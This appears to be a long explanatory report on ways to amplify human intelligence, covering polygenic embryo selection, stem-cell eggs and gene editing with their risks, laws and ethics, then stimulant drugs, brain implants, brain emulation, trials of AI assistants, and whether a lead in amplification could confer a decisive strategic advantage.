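The first careful estimate of what parents could gain by choosing embryos with an existing polygenic score was discouraging. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the scores of the time, which explained about 5 per cent of the variance. They also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

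Shai Carmi, one of the team's leaders, was more hopeful about the long run. PET's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* quotes him as saying that bigger gains might be possible "in 20 years or so", particularly for IQ. If the newest score holds up, the expected gain from five embryos has roughly doubled in seven years.

Herasight now sells IQ predictions for embryos. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports a claim by one of the company's scientists that parents could raise their child's expected IQ by up to 9 points by choosing among them. With the corrected version of the published score, a couple would need about 20 embryos to expect that much, which is unusually many. Herasight charges up to $50,000, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Herasight's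 rival Nucleus Genomics launched a $5,999 service that covers intelligence along with baldness and left-handedness.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev gives a lower estimate of the maximum gain in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large study of siblings suggested that common variants directly explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ scores. From that figure, Gusev calculates that using even the best possible score based on common variants to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. By comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.

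Gusev and the companies disagree less than they appear to, and most of the remaining difference comes from the correction for test error. Without that correction, using the published score to choose among ten embryos gains 5.8 points, just inside Gusev's limit. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit for common variants at 9 points, using estimates from unrelated people. To get much beyond that, researchers would have to measure the effects of rare variants, which is difficult because few people carry each one.

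Marketing can make a small gain sound large. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, on how parents would respond to a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. An average gain of 5.3 IQ points would roughly triple a child's chance of an IQ above 145, from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 250, but the child would still be more than 99 per cent likely to have an IQ below 145.

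The American Society for Reproductive Medicine gives a medical example of the same effect in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). It notes that a 35 per cent cut in the risk of type 1 diabetes lowers the absolute risk by only 0.12 percentage points, because the disease is rare. The society says clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening for disease, and it considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

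*Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) applies the quoted phrase to screening for most traits and diseases. The phrase is probably too harsh for IQ, since a score that predicts differences between siblings measures something real. But nobody has confirmed the gain in children who were selected as embryos. *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the data on polygenic screening come from models rather than clinical results.

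### More embryos and repeated selection

The main limit on embryo selection is the supply of eggs. Biologists hope to remove this limit by growing eggs from ordinary body cells. They would turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell, and then guide these through the stages that produce eggs. A similar process would produce sperm. The hardest stage is meiosis, the division that leaves an egg or sperm with 23 chromosomes instead of 46.

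Selecting from a thousand embryos would bring the expected gain to about 15 points with the present score. Testing them would cost between $1 million and $2.5 million at the prices Martschenko and Trejo give, which are $1,000 an embryo at Genomic Prediction and $2,500 at its rival Orchid.

Repeated selection, which *SRG 4* calls "iterated embryo selection", would need far fewer embryos. A laboratory would choose the best of ten embryos, grow stem cells from it and turn them into eggs or sperm. It would combine these with eggs or sperm made from another couple's best embryo, choose the best of the resulting embryos, and repeat the process as many times as it liked before anyone became pregnant. Each generation would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ordinary selection would have limited effects for decades, but that combining it with eggs and sperm made from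 stem cells could have very large effects.

If every round gained as much as the first, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 37 points with the present score and 58 with Shulman and Bostrom's assumed spread. The actual gains would be smaller, because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation for the next and the score gradually becomes less accurate. Many of the variants in a score are only markers that tend to sit near the variants that affect intelligence, and every round of reproduction shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants.

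Repeated selection would also involve inbreeding if the laboratory crossed embryos from the same couple. Avoiding this for five rounds would take 32 unrelated founders, each of whom would contribute only about 3 per cent of the final child's DNA. A couple who wanted a child that was recognisably theirs would have to accept fewer rounds or some inbreeding.

### Choosing chromosomes and editing genes

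Chromosome selection would keep the child fully related to both parents. Each parent has 22 pairs of chromosomes, excluding the sex chromosomes, and passes on one from each pair more or less at random, usually after the two swap some segments. A laboratory that could always choose the better chromosome would make 44 favourable choices, and their effects would add up. In an ordinary embryo, the effects of favourable and unfavourable chromosomes mostly cancel out. The expected gain is about five times the spread among embryos, or roughly 24 points with the present score and 38 with a spread of 7.5.

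That would be as good as several rounds of selection and would not need other founders. The obstacle is that someone would have to identify the chosen chromosomes, gather them into one cell without damaging them, and produce a working egg or sperm. Nobody has done this with human cells.

Germline editing could go further still, because it does not depend on which variants the parents carry. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits. Selection works even when a variant is only a marker, but an edit does nothing unless it changes the variant that affects the brain. If researchers guessed right half the time, they would need 300 edits.

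The risk of error also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the DNA, 300 edits would have a 26 per cent chance of causing it at least once. Editing stem cells first would help, because a laboratory could check the cells and grow eggs only from the undamaged ones. Editing on this scale therefore probably also depends on eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

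Bostrom also considered genetic "spell-checking", which would replace the rare mutations that everyone carries with the common versions. Many of these mutations are probably slightly harmful, so an editor would not need to know exactly what each one does. It is uncertain how much intelligence this would add, since some of the mutations do nothing and a few may be useful.

### What works in animals and people

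The main step already works in mice. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts how, in 2016, the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The eggs produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had young of their own.

Conception, a Californian company that works with Hayashi, announced in June 2026 that it had repeated part of this with human cells. It turned blood cells into stem cells and grew them into miniature ovaries containing primary oocytes, an early stage of the egg. The oocytes cannot yet be fertilised, because they still have to grow and complete meiosis. Raj (2026), in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*, reports that the company makes thousands of the miniature ovaries, containing millions of future egg cells. When a woman asked whether to hold off freezing more of her eggs,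 Conception's chief executive said freezing them was probably still a good idea.

A group in Oregon took a different approach in 2025 and produced embryos. The researchers replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with that of a skin cell, then made the egg expel half of its chromosomes. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana*, they made 82 eggs this way, and about 9 per cent grew to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos. Every embryo had chromosome errors that would have kept it from becoming a healthy baby. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it could help infertile couples yet never supply the hundreds of embryos that amplification would require.

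Progress with sperm is similar. Researchers have produced early stages of sperm development from stem cells, but none matured fully (Infobae, *Espermatozoides cultivados en laboratorio*, 2026). Delange (2026) discusses claims of human sperm grown outside the body, and the scientific and safety problems that remain, in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*.

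Human germline editing has hardly advanced beyond one notorious experiment. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Animals have had many more edits. In 2023 the American company eGenesis described pigs with 69 edits, bred as possible organ donors, but 59 of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one tool could make all 59. Variants that affect intelligence are scattered across the genome and mostly need separate tools. Anomaly, whose company would benefit from a better method, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

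### Medical risks

Fertility treatment is physically demanding and carries risks, and some couples now go through it only to have embryos to choose from. The risks of the selection itself are harder to assess. A variant that raises intelligence may also affect other traits. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents could unknowingly pick an embryo prone to a disease the test had missed.

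The evidence on side effects is fairly encouraging for small gains. In a large study of American children, those with higher scores for intelligence had slightly fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic traits. But the study compared children from different families, which may differ in other ways. Gusev also notes a puzzling result from one study of UK Biobank volunteers, in which the direct effects of variants on a person's IQ were negatively correlated with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Nobody has a good explanation for this. It could be a statistical artefact, but it suggests that researchers do not fully understand what the scores measure.

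One round of selection produces a child the same couple could have conceived naturally, but many rounds would produce one they could not. Chickens bred for fast growth often have leg and heart problems.

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells add other dangers. Cells pick up mutations as they grow in the laboratory. Some genes also carry chemical marks that depend on which parent they came from, and the body erases and rewrites these marks when it makes eggs or sperm. A laboratory would have to do the same, because errors in the marks can cause serious developmental disorders. Tests in mice can find problems that appear early in life, but mice live only about two years, so the tests cannot rule out problems that appear in people at 50.

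### Law

The law in many places allows less than the technology can do. Britain permits embryo screening only to avoid serious diseases, and it bars clinics from using laboratory-grown eggs or sperm in treatment. In the countries that have ratified it, the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, prohibits deliberate changes to the genes of a person's descendants. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

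The United States has no federal law on which traits parents may select, and clinics may ignore the advice of their professional societies. American parents can therefore freely buy embryo selection, which is a weak form of amplification. Embryo editing is the most powerful genetic method, but since 2015 Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending laws that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

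These laws could change, and there appears to be some demand. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, people were more comfortable with screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The choice was hypothetical, so the survey probably overstates how many people would go through fertility treatment for a few IQ points.

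Infertility treatments may lead to the selection of embryos for intelligence. A regulator who approves eggs made from stem cells for a woman without working ovaries will find it difficult to stop her from having more embryos than she needs and choosing among them. Repeated selection would be easier to prohibit, because its only purpose is to change the child's traits and it produces several generations of embryos that nobody intends to bring to birth.

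### Ethical objections

Some people object to embryo selection whether or not it works. The Heritage Foundation's *The Dark World of Custom-Ordered Children* argues that it makes a child a product for parents to browse and discard. Anyone who thinks embryos have the moral status of persons will object more strongly as the number of embryos grows, since choosing one of 1,000 leaves 999 unused. Katie Hasson, who directs the Center for Genetics and Society, an American organisation critical of human genetic engineering, sees the industry's wider plans as an attempt to produce a superior form of humanity.

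Other objections are about how the children will fare in their families. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents who have paid for a clever child may blame the child for doing badly at school. The ASRM committee also worries about younger siblings. Parents usually have their favourite embryo transferred first, so a second child could learn that they were ranked second before birth. With gains this small, the predicted difference between two siblings would often be wrong, but the family might believe it anyway.

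Access is unequal too. Martschenko and Trejo put one cycle of fertility treatment at $15,000 to $20,000, and most couples need three or four cycles to succeed. The scores work best for people of European ancestry, which would widen the gap further. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. That advantage is currently small compared with what the same money buys in schooling and housing, but a gain of 30 points would not be.

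Defenders of embryo selection reply that it can't wrong the child who is born, because that child would not exist if the parents had chosen a different embryo. This reply doesn't apply to editing, which changes an embryo that might have become a person anyway and could leave that person worse off. De Araujo's *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* therefore examines the two methods separately. The reply also doesn't answer objections about third parties, such as disabled people who fear that support for them will shrink as fewer children are born with their conditions.

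### Adding up the dates

Strong genetic amplification requires a working method, permission to use it and about 20 years for the children to grow up. Advocates and sceptics agree about the 20 years but differ widely on the method and the permission.

Benson-Tilsen's guess of five to ten years for the method assumed a budget of up to $1 billion. Benson-Tilsen thinks existing genetic data are probably already good enough to make a child likely to have a world-class intellect, and that the missing part is stem-cell biology. The arithmetic only partly supports the claim about the data. With the present score, five rounds of selection would raise the expected IQ of an average couple's child from 100 to at most 137. Parents whose children would otherwise average 130 might have a child in the 160s, which would certainly count as world class. With present scores, these methods would fall far short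 of the 105-point gain in Benson-Tilsen's most ambitious standard.

Scientists who work on human eggs are more cautious about the biology. Paula Amato, one of the Oregon researchers, says in Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025) that their work will take at least ten years to help infertile patients. Those patients would want one healthy baby, not repeated selection, which would need further testing after that. The most cautious estimate is still the 50-year guess from the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay.

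| Assumption, counting from late 2026 | First strongly amplified births | They turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A method after 5 years, with immediate permission | 2032 | 2052 |
| A method after 10 years, with immediate permission | 2037 | 2057 |
| Stem-cell eggs for patients after 10 years, then 10 years of testing for repeated selection | 2047 | 2067 |
| Regulators first wait for a lightly altered generation to grow up | 2056 | 2076 |

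The top two rows assume that some country allows the method as soon as it exists, when almost all the safety evidence would come from animals and parents would be volunteering their children for the first human trial. The third row seems more realistic if infertility treatment goes well. A serious accident with one of the first babies from stem-cell eggs could delay everything by many years, as the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a young volunteer, delayed gene therapy in 1999.

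Money and better laboratory tools, including AI, could shorten the research. They can shorten safety trials less, because those have to follow children as they develop, and they can't make the children grow up faster.

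## What drugs, implants, brain emulation and AI assistants can do

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for genetically amplified children to grow up. It could help people who already have training and jobs, and its first users could consent to the risk. But so far, drugs, implants and brain emulation have produced little or no amplification in healthy adults. AI assistants have greatly increased what people can get done, but the AI does a growing share of the thinking.

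### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, is a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It slows the reabsorption of two of the brain's chemical messengers, dopamine and norepinephrine, so more of both stays active between neurons. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, keeps people awake and alert. Many healthy people take one or the other hoping to think better.

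*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of ways to improve mental performance, cites an early meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate trials) that found methylphenidate improved memory by 1.4 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points on the IQ scale. But *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that the same analysis found no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, the ability to plan and to control one's behaviour. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues published a broader set of meta-analyses, which put the overall effect of methylphenidate at about 0.21 standard deviations and that of modafinil at 0.12. If those effects carried over fully to IQ, which nobody has shown, they would amount to about 3 and 2 points, and they would wear off within hours.

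The benefits are also narrow. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on tests of delayed recall, which suggests that the drugs help the brain store memories. Modafinil helps tired people more than rested ones, but *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that repeated doses did not stop performance from declining during a long period without sleep. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that the drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

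Most of these trials used simple tests. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) used a harder one in *Not so smart?*. Forty healthy adults took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on different days and worked on knapsack problems, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent more time and moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move gained them less, and their final solutions were slightly worse than on the placebo. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

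Chess players responded similarly. In a 2017 trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues, 39 players thought for longer on methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine and lost more games on time, so their results over 3,059 games did not improve. When games lost on time were excluded, players did score better on methylphenidate and modafinil. Extra effort may therefore help when time is not limited, though excluding those games also removes losses caused by slow thinking.

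The drugs may appeal to people partly because they make dull work more interesting. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes research in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in mathematical exercises. That could help someone finish a thesis without improving the ideas in it. The main obstacle to larger gains is that a healthy brain already regulates its chemical messengers closely, so increasing one can easily raise it too far. Bowman's result for the best performers fits this explanation.

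Electrical stimulation has not done much better than drugs. The most common method passes a weak current through the scalp. Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled trials of single sessions in 2015 and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people, although other researchers objected to how they had grouped the studies. Electrodes inside the brain can be more precise. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 epilepsy patients who already had such electrodes for medical reasons. A computer stimulated each patient's brain when it detected that the brain was storing words poorly, which improved recall by about 15 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a fault that healthy people don't have.

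### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, usually in the areas that control movement. The user tries to move a hand or to speak, and software learns which patterns of activity go with each attempt. The software can then move a cursor, type a letter or produce speech, even if the nerves that normally carry the command no longer work.

In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to start a pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can sell a device, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Neuralink had more than 30 trial participants by then. To implant the device, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the brain. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports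 that one participant in the company's speech trial reached 75 words a minute in October, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent.

The best evidence that brain implants are useful in everyday life comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He used an implant for two years without researchers present and worked full time, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026).

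Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, implants electrodes without opening the skull. Doctors pass a mesh of electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the brain's movement area. *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026) reports that the first ten users learned to send messages, shop and manage their bank accounts. The operation is easier but the signal is poorer, because the electrodes record through the vessel wall and can reach only places that have a blood vessel. On 12 November Synchron stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second version because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. It said it had found no danger to patients.

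Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Its January 2026 announcement of about $250 million in funding described a research programme but gave no results from human users.

### Ten bits per second

Musk has promised that the output of Neuralink's implant will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) give a reason to doubt that this would help. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

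They work this out for a typist as follows.

1. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second.
2. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 characters a second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information.
4. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second.

Finger speed does not seem to be what limits how fast people take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

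| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with a headband that needs no surgery | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Stanford's implants in 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Typing through an implant at 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Speaking through Neuralink's implant at 75 words a minute | 6 |
| Pointing with an ordinary mouse | 5 to 10 |
| Moving a cursor with Neuralink's implant, best users | Just over 10 |
| Typing by hand at 120 words a minute | 10 |
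| Giving a talk at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards, world record | 18 |

The pointing and text figures are only roughly comparable because they were calculated differently. The headband result is from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the Stanford one from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, and the typing speed from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink's cursor rate is the company's own figure, as given in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The best implants have caught up with the hand in less than a decade, at least for pointing.

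The figure of ten bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, prefers to say that people stay below 50 (*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Even 50 bits a second is a tiny fraction of what a computer could accept.

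A more serious objection is that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and bodies, so thoughts may run faster inside the head and an implant could release them. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". Because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, all of them seem to be present at once, when they actually come one at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats the speed of any hidden stream of thought as an open question.

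Jiang also separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record, how much information software can decode from that activity, and how much the user means to express. A word can be active in the brain because someone is reading it, considering it or deliberately not saying it. An implant that transmitted every active word would produce more data without communicating more of what the user meant, and the user would have to check what it had sent.

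Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a data rate of more than 200 bits a second. Researchers measured this by playing sounds to sheep and testing how well the implant's signals identified the sounds, so it doesn't show how fast a person could communicate with the device. The experience of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, suggests that the number of electrodes matters less than it seems. Most of his electrodes stopped working when the threads slipped out of place, but Popular Science reports Musk's claim that Arbaugh beat the previous speed record with 10 to 15 per cent of them.

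### Why restoring a function is different

Implants help people with paralysis a great deal because they bypass a blockage that healthy people, who can already type and talk, don't have. Before his operation, Arbaugh controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*. Patients have returned to work and study with implants that carry about 10 bits a second, a tenth of the 100 that Vinge had in mind for stroke victims.

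Faster output through an implant would not make a person much more intelligent. Zheng and Meister estimate that a 10,000-word scientific paper contains about 50,000 bits, which a typist could enter in 83 minutes. The paper takes months because the author has to work out what to write, so an implant that cut the typing to one minute would save only 82 minutes of that time.

An implant that raises intelligence would have to improve the thinking itself, probably by sending signals into the brain as well as reading them. Signals can restore a damaged sense, as in a 2025 trial of a small chip under the retina, where 26 of 32 patients with macular degeneration saw meaningfully better after a year. Knowledge is harder to deliver, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom gave this as a reason nobody could simply download the contents of one brain into another.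 Physical skills have the same problem. Jiang points out that a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, hearing and way of correcting errors.

An implant could also connect the brain to an AI that already thinks well. Neuralink's engineers have built a feature that lets a user call up Grok, the AI from another of Musk's companies, without speaking or using their hands. This is valuable to someone who can do neither, but anyone else can use the same AI on a phone without the risks of brain surgery.

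### Whole brain emulation

Brain emulation is an odd way to amplify living adults, because the scanning destroys the brain. Researchers would amplify the copy, and better scanning technology wouldn't settle the philosophical question of whether the copy would be the same person.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour, from an emulation, which has to produce it through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of that person would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

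Mapping neurons is the most advanced part of brain emulation. Electron microscopes photograph slices of tissue tens of nanometres thick, software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map by 2025 | Cost at $100 per neuron |
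|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | $14 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the brain | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | $8.6 trillion |

Mapping a human brain for $30 billion would require cutting the cost per neuron by a further factor of nearly 300, to 35 cents. The actual reduction needed is probably larger, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes, so tracings of them take longer to correct. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that the data for even a small mammal's brain could fill an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

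A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong the connections are, which chemicals the neurons use or how they respond to hormones. Researchers try to fill these gaps by recording the brain's activity before they slice it. They can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but no method has captured every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Few data sets combine a wiring map with recordings from the same individual. One covers a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and includes activity from about 75,000 neurons.

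Computing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than data. Researchers have already run networks close to the size of a human brain, with greatly simplified neurons. In late 2025, a team that included Anton Arkhipov simulated a mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team based the connections on general data about mice rather than tracing them in one animal, so the model did not copy any individual mouse's mind.

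Researchers have come closest to emulating a brain with the fruit fly. A model built from the fly's wiring map correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. However, the brain model gave broad commands, and separate software controlled the leg movements. The model does not learn as a living fly does.

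Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so more money could speed it up considerably. They want complete data on worms, flies and fish first, to find out which biological details matter. If an emulation needs the state of individual molecules, researchers will have to remake today's maps in much greater detail. Emulating a human brain before general AI arrives would therefore require either a very long delay in AI development or a great deal of help from AI.

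### Trials of AI assistants

AI assistants need no surgery or medical approval. A person describes a task, the model searches, calculates, drafts or writes code, and the person decides what to do with the result. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40 per cent faster and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, which are much larger gains than any drug has produced.

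Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran another experiment that year, with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked 25 per cent faster and gave clearly better answers. On a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who worked without it.

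In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to hurt performance when the task was to choose between given options and to improve it when the task was to create something. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse.

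Those experiments used much weaker AI than today's, and many of the systems were simple classifiers. But the last finding has become more important as AI has overtaken people at more tasks. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent. Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap in a study of nearly 1,300 members of the British public, published in 2026. Language models alone identified a relevant medical condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. The people consulting the models often left out important details or did not take up the models' correct suggestions.

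Experienced programmers have gained more as the tools improved. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 of them took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, returning participants took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the true figure could be from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The estimate probably understates the time saved, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

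None of this shows that the people themselves become cleverer, and some evidence suggests that AI help can make them learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils a chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48 per cent, but when they lost the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. Adults may also learn less with AI. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, while those who learned without it scored 67 per cent.

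### Whether the person still adds anything

In a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, where entrants could use any computers and advisers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players but were very good at deciding which program to consult about each position. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. The programs then improved until they rarely made a mistake that a person could catch. Correspondence players are still allowed to use them, and nearly all top correspondence games now end in draws.

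Some mathematical research has reached a similar point. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The three researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked, simplified and clarified its work.

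A useful test of whether such work counts as amplification is whether the result depends on who the person is. By that test, the 2005 tournament showed amplification, because people with similar computers got very different results. Another competent team could probably have checked the spanning-tree algorithm just as well, so that result is better counted as an achievement of AI, even though three people are credited with it.

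Many uses of AI fall between these cases. For example, agents are still weak at planning research, and a good researcher with AI can do much more in that work than a poor one. A commenter in *SRG 4* argued in 2014 that a person and an AI together would always be cleverer than the AI, because the person would cover its weaknesses. This holds only while the AI has weaknesses that a person can cover and the person knows when to step in. The diagnostic trials suggest that people are often bad at knowing when to step in, even when the AI has weaknesses they could cover.

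If AI assistants count as amplification, amplification has arrived before general AI, as Vinge expected. But this kind of amplification can't get far ahead of AI, because each gain comes from a better model, which the companies that build AI can use as soon as anyone else.

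## Whether a lead in amplification could put others at the leader's mercy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the period, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. One that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because someone who can kill millions with an engineered disease does not thereby control any government, and a ruler has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

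A lead in amplification would give this kind of advantage only if

- the leader improved faster than rivals could copy the improvements;
- the leader kept the method secret, or kept others from using it;
- greater intelligence produced weapons, wealth or control over things that other people need;
- the leader was willing to use them.

### The size of a lead

Suppose the leader's capability, measured by economic output or by how much research it can do, doubles every *D* years, and rivals follow the same path *L* years behind. The leader has then had time for *L*/*D* more doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of

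2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

The world economy has recently doubled about every 20 years. If capability grew at that pace, a four-year lead would make the leader 1.15 times as capable as its rivals. If capability doubled every six months, the same lead would make the leader 256 times as capable.

| Doubling time | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 4 years | Lead of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
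| 10 years | 1.07 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 months | 4 | 256 | About 1 million |

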